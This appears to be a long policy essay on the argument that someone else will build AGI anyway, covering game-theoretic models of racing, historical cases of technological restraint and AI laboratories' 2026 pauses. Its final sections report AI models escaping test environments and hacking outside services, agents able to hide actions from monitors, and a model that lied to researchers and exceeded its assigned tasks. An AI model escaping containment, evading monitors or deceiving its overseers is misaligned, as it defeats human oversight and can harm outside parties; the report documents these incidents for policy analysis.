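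The "someone" in this argument includes the people making it. Suppose that everyone at a football match is standing because the people in front are standing. A spectator who sat down alone would only spoil his own view, but if everyone sat down, no one would need to stand. In the same way, each of five laboratories could build AGI because it expects the other four to. Each would be right about the others, but only because all five acted on the same expectation.

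The claim that abstaining barely changes when AGI arrives depends on how far behind the competitors are. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward. Followers can distil a leading model by training their own model on its answers, or they can steal it. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies reach level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. If the leader stopped, the laboratories just behind would soon take its place.

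The same evidence can count against the premise. If followers keep up by copying the leader, they will slow down once they have nothing new to copy. Joining the race can also bring in more competitors. Altman proposed OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be first, former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later founded xAI. We can't know how fast AI would have moved without OpenAI, but its founding probably made a difference.

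There is a serious case that careful developers make AGI safer. Alignment researchers may need the most capable models to study and to use as research assistants. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on safety. A developer that found a way to keep AI under control would also have good reason to share it, since nobody wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about the devices it used to prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons.

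However, Aschenbrenner's version of this premise conflicts with the previous one. The longer a laboratory's lead over its rivals, the more time it has to work on safety, but the more its withdrawal would delay AGI. A laboratory can avoid this conflict only if it makes AGI safer in a way that doesn't depend on a lead, such as publishing its safety research or supporting regulation, and it may not need to build AGI to do either.

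*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason for doubt, using a mathematical model of two competing firms. In the model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of what people know about safety. A careful firm that merely keeps level with a reckless one doesn't reduce the risk. To reduce it, the careful firm has to speed up safety research or get its rival to slow down.

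Rendall and colleagues want countries to cooperate, but they admit that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. They also expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI.

These are good reasons to doubt that any agreement could last forever, but a treaty that held for fifteen years would still be useful. The Perry World House contributors still propose new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Within one country the problem is much easier, because a government can pass a law that binds every company at once. The United States and China have at least agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI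 incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

States might also restrain one another without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they worry that it could lead to war. If data centres became too secure to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and a government might order one because it misjudged what a rival was doing.

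Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow automatically. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic man will take the job. Williams objected to moral theories on which George should obviously accept, because they treat what George does himself as no more his responsibility than what the other man would do. People who care only about results won't be persuaded by this. But even for them the argument is incomplete, because it treats building AGI and doing nothing as the only choices. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

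### Five laboratories

A simple calculation shows how much truth there is in the idea that refusing is pointless. Suppose that five laboratories are able to build AGI, and that each has an 80 percent chance of abstaining. If they decide independently, the chance that all five abstain is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

So somebody builds AGI about two times in three, even though each laboratory would probably refuse. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can make something happen, the least cautious of them decides whether it does.

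Each laboratory's choice can matter even if another laboratory is likely to build AGI. If five laboratories could build it and each independently had an 80 percent chance of abstaining, the chance that the other four all abstained would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. In those cases, the fifth laboratory alone would decide whether anyone built AGI. With twenty laboratories, the chance that the other nineteen all abstained would be only 1.4 percent. The argument that someone else will build it is therefore much stronger when many organisations can build AGI. At the moment, only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

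The result also depends on the laboratories deciding independently. If they don't, the chance that they all abstain could be much higher or lower, even if each still has an 80 percent chance of abstaining.

| How the laboratories decide | Chance that all five abstain |
|---|---|
| Whenever four abstain, the fifth builds | 0% |
| Independently | 33% |
| All together | 80% |

In the top row, exactly one laboratory always builds AGI, and each is equally likely to do so. People who say that someone else will always step in have this world in mind. In the bottom row, the five make a single decision and stick to it. An agreement matters because it can move them from one of the upper rows to the bottom one, even if it makes none of them more cautious. If it also included inspections and penalties that raised each laboratory's chance of abstaining to 99 percent, all five would abstain about 95 percent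 of the time even if they decided independently.

However, a failed agreement could leave every laboratory racing at once. In the bottom row, all five laboratories build AGI 20 percent of the time, which would almost never happen if they decided independently. An agreement also does little about a laboratory that stays outside it. If a sixth laboratory had its own 80 percent chance of abstaining, the chance that nobody built AGI would fall from 80 to 64 percent.

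### Two kinds of race

The example above takes the chance of abstaining as given. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps explain why a company or country might race. In the tables below, your country and a rival each choose whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for your country, and the second is how good it is for the rival.

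The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. It uses the numbers with which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the views of people who favour racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, you get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, you get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each of you does better by racing whatever the other does, so you both race and get 2, although you could both have had 3 by holding back. Trust wouldn't help, because even if you were certain the rival would hold back, you would still do better by racing.

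The second table is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. The only difference from the first table is that racing is less attractive. A country that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, because it may lose control of what it builds, and if both countries race, each gets 1.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| You race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

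Now racing makes sense only if you expect the rival to race. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* to you on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one half. Each country needs good evidence that the other will stop, but neither has to be forced to.

An outsider who saw both countries racing couldn't tell which game they were playing, but the remedies are different. Inspections, shared test results and regular talks may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. Suppose a treaty penalizes any country that races. A penalty of 1.5 would reduce the value of racing from 4 to 2.5 against a rival that holds back, and from 2 to 0.5 against one that races. That turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country does best to hold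 back if it trusts the other to do the same. A penalty of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that the AGI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. With these values, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

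This is correct, but only just, because you now get 3 whether you race or not if the rival holds back, and you still do better by racing if the rival races. Racing is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. On their numbers, if there is a 20 percent chance that the rival holds back when you race, holding back is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above about 47 percent. Holding back would be easier to justify if racing alone were worth less than 3, and they do suggest that losing control of AI might be worse than being dominated by a rival.

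*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI safety, classifies AI races differently. It treats races over capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This division seems sensible, because a company gains by having a better model than its rivals but may be glad to adopt an expensive safety test if everyone else does.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how the size of the risk can change the game. In each round, two players who both chose the unsafe option earned 2 each, and two who both chose the safe option earned 1 each. If only one chose the unsafe option, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. A single round considered alone isn't a dilemma, because the players do better by being unsafe together. But unsafe choices also added to the risk of losing everything.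 Over the whole game, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of losing everything. Safety was therefore better for both once *p* was more than about 13 percent. Below that, two selfish players would have gained nothing by agreeing to be safe.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar structure, with firms that can change speed at any time. Pacing, in their model, means keeping level with safety research. If racing brings a constant yearly risk *λ* of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, the firms do better by pacing together than by racing together when

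*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is how fast a firm's profits grow from its own progress at top speed, and *β* is how fast its rival's progress at top speed reduces them. Suppose *α* is 30 percent a year, *β* is 20 percent, and safety research moves at half of top speed. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace. Racing benefits them only if the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 percent.

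Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can persist, as in an assurance game, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Pacing can survive without a government or contract to enforce it because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. But pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Anthropic's unreleased models and METR's redacted report therefore make pacing harder, even if Anthropic had good reasons for the secrecy.

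The model assumes that firms care only about profit and lose only their future profits in a disaster. People who run companies also want to stay alive, which should make them more willing to pace than the model predicts. But the model has only two firms, and a larger group would find it harder to keep watch on one another.

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence. Their preprint, which hasn't been through peer review, describes four possible situations:

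- Safe harmony: both countries fear catastrophe so much that each prefers to pause.
- Preemption: each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, so both race.
- Trust: both would rather pause together than race together, but each worries that the other will cheat.
- Subversion: the leading country prefers to pause, but the one behind sees a chance to overtake it.

In their model, racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. At that figure, a country that was sure to win the race would gain, on average, 0.85 times the value of winning minus 0.15 times the harm of a catastrophe. It would be better off with neither outcome if it thought a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. Almost anyone would say that human extinction is that bad. But a country whose rival is racing can't avoid both outcomes by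 staying out, because it still faces much of the risk and may be dominated as well. This is why preemption is most likely when two countries are almost level.

The outcome in the model also depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues think fear of it is growing, and cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the public doesn't decide whether to race. In November 2026 President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he means it, the United States is probably closer to preemption than the polls suggest.

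### Races that people start by expecting them

A country's decision to race depends on what it expects its rival to do, so talk about a race can help to start one. Researchers had noticed this by 2017, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The paper discusses the dangers of race rhetoric separately from those of a real race, such as developers cutting corners on safety. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI and companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers.

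In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance was in important respects "a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length. He thought that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story was in the West, that many of them stood to profit from it, and that the actual race to AGI was mainly between American companies. If so, the laboratories are using China to explain a race among themselves.

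Alexandr Wang helped spread the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a letter in which he argued, as he had for years, that America was locked in an AI race with China and had to win it. By November 2026, VOA reports, he was warning against a "handover" of society to AI and urging researchers to leave the "default path". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), politicians' talk of an arms race with China has encouraged the United States to sacrifice regulation at home.

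Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't obviously seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They also point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which is odd behaviour for a country in a race. They worry that China may start to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point and call racing a potential "self-fulfilling prophecy".

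Some evidence does point to a race, including Wu's plan for Alibaba and a Reuters report, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Governments don't announce their most secret projects, so the lack of public evidence proves little. The researchers who doubt that there is a race are also fewer than they might appear. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote Rendall's paper as well as their own, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their account of China. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. These four sources may well be right, but they aren't independent of one another.

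The first atomic bomb is a better-documented case of a race against a rival who was barely competing. The scientists who urged the United States to build it feared that Germany would build one first, partly because Heisenberg was there. In late 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that the German project had stayed small since 1942, but the work at Los Alamos continued. Historians know of only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, who left because Germany was not a serious rival.

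Although the American scientists were wrong about Germany, they soon had a real competitor. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies who had passed on details of the American design. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the Americans had shown that it was possible and given Stalin an urgent reason to want one.

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a similar process in ordinary technical change. Economists sometimes say that a technology follows a "natural trajectory", such as a steady increase in mechanisation. According to *Machines and Us*, a review of the book in Christianity Today, MacKenzie is unconvinced and thinks such trajectories persist partly because people expect them to. Engineers who believe the next improvement is coming work on it, managers pay for it, and firms that have doubts join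 in for fear of being left behind. Everyone then sees the improvement as proof that the trajectory was natural. Meanwhile the alternatives get little money, so no one finds out how good they might have been.

Moore's law is a good example of a prediction that came true partly because people acted on it, since chip companies planned their research around it. The growth of AI models may be another. Companies spend more on computing power each year because they expect larger models to be better and expect their rivals to spend more too. Some of the progress comes from this spending, so a chart of past progress doesn't show what would happen if the companies lost confidence.

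But expecting a technology doesn't guarantee that it will arrive. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason. The United States and Britain were alarmed and soon started large programmes of their own. The predicted race took place, but it didn't produce reasoning machines because nobody yet knew how to make them. Belief can also start a race to AGI, but whether anyone succeeds depends partly on how hard AGI is to build.

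### Who can use the argument

The argument gets weaker as the person or group making it gets larger. An engineer at a large laboratory can say with some confidence that if she resigns, the company will hire somebody else. A laboratory can say something similar about its rivals, though with only five laboratories it would often be wrong. The American government can't make the argument about American companies, because it could stop all of them with one law. It can make it only about other countries, as China can about the United States. The countries capable of building AGI can't make it collectively, because nobody else could build AGI if they all stopped.

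So even when its premises are true, the argument supports the conclusion that each builder is powerless alone, not that they are powerless together. In G. A. Cohen's terms, AGI would arrive because of what the builders do, including what they do because they expect each other to do it. Stopping would still not be easy. Two governments might both understand that they are in an assurance game and still not trust each other enough to hold back. They would also have to watch other countries, since one with enough chips could build AGI while they waited.

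## Technologies that were refused, delayed or stopped

Scientists, companies and governments have sometimes held back from technologies that somebody had good reason to build. In 1977, Winner doubted that anyone would do this at the research stage. He called a slowdown or moratorium unthinkable and wrote that history offered little evidence of people suppressing their own work because it might harm humanity. He mentioned one recent moratorium, on some genetic experiments in 1974 and 1975, but thought it predictable that it hadn't lasted.

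### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better.

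The scientists who requested the pause had no power to enforce it, but no one is known to have defied it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under new rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The American government's main funder of medical research adopted similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than feared.

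Winner wrote that the scientists had decided existing safeguards were adequate, which is unfair, since they adopted new ones. He also judged the moratorium on recombinant DNA research by its length, although its organisers only wanted time to work out precautions. He remarked that nobody wins a Nobel Prize by suppressing a fruitful technique. Berg, who led the call for the moratorium, won one in 1980 for his work on recombinant DNA.

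The 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments worked partly because the whole field stopped at once. If Paul Berg had stopped alone, other laboratories could have done the experiments and taken the credit. The field was also small, and most of its members depended on public grants, which they could lose by ignoring the rules. AI laboratories pay for their own research, and one that stopped alone would lose customers as well as credit.

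### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. Less than a year later, nineteen European countries signed an agreement to ban the cloning of human beings. The United States never passed a national ban, though President Clinton withheld federal money and several states made human cloning illegal. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned baby.

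Laws and disgust probably explain part of why people haven't pursued human cloning, but the temptation was also weak. Hardly anyone wants a clone, and couples who can't conceive have better options. The procedure also fails most of the time. In 2018, Chinese scientists who had cloned macaques reported placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and getting two healthy infants. Trying this with women would be very dangerous.

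Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit, is tempting because it might prevent disease. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to try it yet. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

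One man with ordinary equipment broke that restraint. But his colleagues condemned him, and no one is known to have followed his example, so the restraint partly recovered. Investors are now testing it again. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, had raised $30 million to study embryo editing. The company says it will go no further unless it can show that the procedure is safe. The field could survive He Jiankui's violation because it harmed, at most, a few children and their descendants. People who fear AGI think a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

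### Three governments and three weapons or machines

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. Airlines ordered more than a hundred, and by 1971 the government had spent about $1 billion. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise around airports, the sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Supporters answered that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would build one anyway and take the market. In March 1971 Congress cut off the money, with the Senate voting 51 to 46.

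Supporters of an American supersonic airliner were right that someone else would build one. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and a Soviet airliner did so for a few months in 1977 and 1978. But they were wrong that America would suffer by staying out. Only two airlines bought Concorde, and the British and French governments never recovered its development costs. American regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban held until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.

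Sweden gave up its pursuit of nuclear weapons, which would have been valuable to a small country near the Soviet Union. It began nuclear weapons research in 1945, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly called for a bomb. Military planners had about a hundred small warheads in mind. The governing Social Democrats were divided, with the party's women's organisation strongly opposed, and they repeatedly put off the decision while scientists kept studying the subject as "protection research". Meanwhile the bomb looked more expensive, and the armed forces realised that it would use up money they wanted for aircraft. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and has kept to it.

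Swedish officials had also come to expect that the United States would help them in a war. Having an ally with the bomb made it easier for Sweden to refuse its own. A country can refuse AGI on the same terms only if it is content for an ally to build AGI first.

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. It was in America's interest for no country to have them. Nixon's advisers had told him that they were unreliable on a battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred enemies, and that biological weapons, being cheap, would mostly help poorer countries.

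The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people under cover of a civilian drugs organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The convention included no inspections, so the Soviet government had little reason to expect exposure. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. When two countries cannot check on each other, both can end up building weapons they would rather not build.

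The United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons for 57 years, even though the Soviet Union cheated. It could do so because it had other ways to respond to a biological attack. If one country secretly built superintelligence, its rivals might have no comparable substitute.

### Fission and the hydrogen bomb

Early in 1939, soon after he heard about fission, the physicist Leo Szilard asked other physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on it, because he feared a German bomb. Most were willing to consider it. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues refused, and in April they published evidence that each fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear energy and explosives.

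Szilard's first attempt to keep fission results secret failed because every laboratory had to take part and the physicists at one refused. A second attempt was more successful. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists set up a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission, and authors agreed to delay publication. One result they withheld concerned graphite, which can slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this set them back.

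In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed from this secrecy that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

The hydrogen bomb is the clearest case of a government considering restraint and rejecting it. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash programme to build one. Two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because instruments would probably detect any test.

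Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that by most accounts took seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one and, when his advisers said yes, concluded that he had no choice. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb in 1955. Soviet physicists had been working on designs since the 1940s, so American restraint alone probably wouldn't have prevented a Soviet bomb. But nobody in the American government proposed to Stalin the pledge Fermi and Rabi had suggested, under which countries would promise not to develop the weapon. The pledge might well have failed, but it was never tried, so the case can't show that an agreement was impossible.

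### Collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has looked for such cases systematically. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned, often when many thought them inevitable. They include "death dust" (radioactive material for use as a weapon), nuclear-powered aircraft, a bomb proposed by Edward Teller with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, and an American plan to surround the Earth with half a billion copper needles that would reflect radio signals. In an online comment, Maas described a full collection of about 160 candidates, though he said many still needed much more analysis.

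Restraint in this report means a deliberate decision to refuse, delay, limit or stop a technology, and several cases on the list don't fit that definition. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so nobody decided on that delay. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because no one thought of it. Soviet officials abandoned an early computer network after bureaucratic infighting. Maas mentions that electric cars lost out to petrol cars partly because petrol cars were seen as more masculine, but the batteries were surely a reason too. Even the famous firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan, which he puts at 250 years, was looser than its reputation suggests. Later historians have found that the government licensed guns rather than abolishing them and that villagers kept many for hunting and scaring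 animals off their crops.

Maas's figures on nuclear weapons are more useful. He reports that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries are generally thought to have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, so between two thirds and three quarters of the governments that considered the bomb went without it. That is impressive restraint, but the bomb still exists. The danger from nuclear weapons depends greatly on how many countries have them. If the main danger of AGI comes from the first one built, it would be little comfort that three quarters of the possible builders had abstained.

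The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on them. That excludes many familiar examples. Sweden had selfish reasons for refusing nuclear weapons, cloning offered too little gain, and the supersonic airliner would probably have lost money. The recombinant DNA moratorium nearly qualifies, but the scientists were also protecting themselves, since laboratory workers would have been the first to be infected.

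Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people regularly turn down valuable technologies, often without any agreement between countries. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. She says American regulators blocked human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s. The vaccine's potential value was huge, so the example shows that people don't refuse only useless technologies. But most of that value would have gone to patients, many of them in poor countries, who had no say in the rules. With AI, the companies and governments making the decisions are the ones who expect to gain the most, and they can lobby.

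Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, is another of Grace's examples. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test a balloon in northern Sweden. The flight wouldn't have released anything, but it was a step toward releasing a small quantity of particles to study how they reflect sunlight. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, objected that the team hadn't consulted the people who lived there. The team cancelled the flight, and in 2024 it gave up the whole project. Winner's example of people who had technology happen to them was also a Sámi community, the Skolts. This time Sámi representatives heard about the test beforehand and stopped it, though it helped that no company stood to lose money.

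Garrison Lovely uses history to answer the effective accelerationists. Their manifesto, which he quotes in Obsolete, describes progress as a ratchet that "only ever turns in one direction". Concorde is a counterexample, since passengers could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound in 1976 and can't now. Lovely concludes that no technology is inevitable, not even AGI, because people have shaped the forces behind technology before. The cases support his argument against fatalism, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely anyone is to refuse AGI, which depends on how closely it resembles the things people have refused.

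### Cases that are missing and cases that were easy

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but unbuilt weapons get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. When people learn that a state dropped a promising technology, they also tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to develop it. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true, but in a few cases he finds that states held back because of worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

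A second bias runs the other way. The easiest technologies to refuse are those that are expensive, unpleasant or not very useful, so a list of refusals will be full of them. Copper needles in orbit and atomic aeroplanes are poor evidence about a technology that might make its owners rich. A longer list may just contain more easy cases, so it would help more to look at what happened to a few technologies that were about as tempting as AGI. The hydrogen bomb is probably the closest example in this section, and Truman approved its development.

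Restraint can also end. It is too early to say that human cloning has been refused for good, just as nobody in 2020 could have said how long the ban on supersonic flight over land would last. While a restraint is still in place, we know only how long it has lasted so far.

Maas doesn't expect restraint in AI to be easy. He notes that states have found it easier to abandon a technology when its development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Several competing companies are developing AI, and they have products to sell at every stage. Of these conditions, only public dislike has clearly strengthened since he wrote in 2022.

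### The laboratories in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for more capable models. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change makes the argument that someone else will build it part of company policy. If every laboratory adopted the same rule, only one that was comfortably ahead would ever pause, and none would pause in a close race, when they would have the least time for safety work.

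Five months later OpenAI did pause, after an accident. In July its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research tasks in which they could run code. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

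OpenAI says that meeting the higher security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had an obvious interest in sounding responsible, but the delay was real, and OpenAI chose it without an order from any government. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company.

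Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly set-up security tests. On 31 August, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

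In a trial review earlier in the year, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research had also found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI told both groups it had fixed everything affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI took eleven days to satisfy itself that it could resume training, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

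OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of commercial restraint, because the company had a product to sell. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but cancelled it. Drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that in tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

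Customers who were waiting for an improved Astra in October waited at most about seven weeks. OpenAI might fairly say that this is how a safety process should work, since it withheld a faulty product and sold a better one. It also gave up very little, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and an assistant that lies to its users is hard to sell to businesses.

These were all delays by single firms. OpenAI paused training twice, for a total of 25 days, and neither pause coincided with an agreed pause elsewhere. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed over a period that includes both pauses. A company can make its own models safer by pausing, and the incidents suggest that OpenAI's models needed it. To delay AGI, the other laboratories would have to stop too, as the biologists did in 1974.

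### Texas stops its data centres, for a while

The largest government-imposed interruption to AI in 2026 came from Greg Abbott, the conservative governor of Texas. On 3 August he ordered regulators to audit every data centre that wanted to connect to the state's grid and to halt approvals in the meantime, as Cobler reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026). On 21 September he extended the halt to environmental permits, with no fixed end date. He wanted to know how the projects would affect the grid, household bills and water supplies, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026), and he didn't mention the dangers of superintelligence as a reason.

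It is hard to say how much Greg Abbott's pause on data center approvals in Texas stopped. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large projects could face delays and that the order did not cover many others. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* puts the number at more than 1,800 projects, which had asked for 474 gigawatts. That is over five times the record demand on the Texas grid in 2023, so developers can't have expected to build most of them. Some developers were planning their own gas-fired power stations to avoid the queue for a grid connection.

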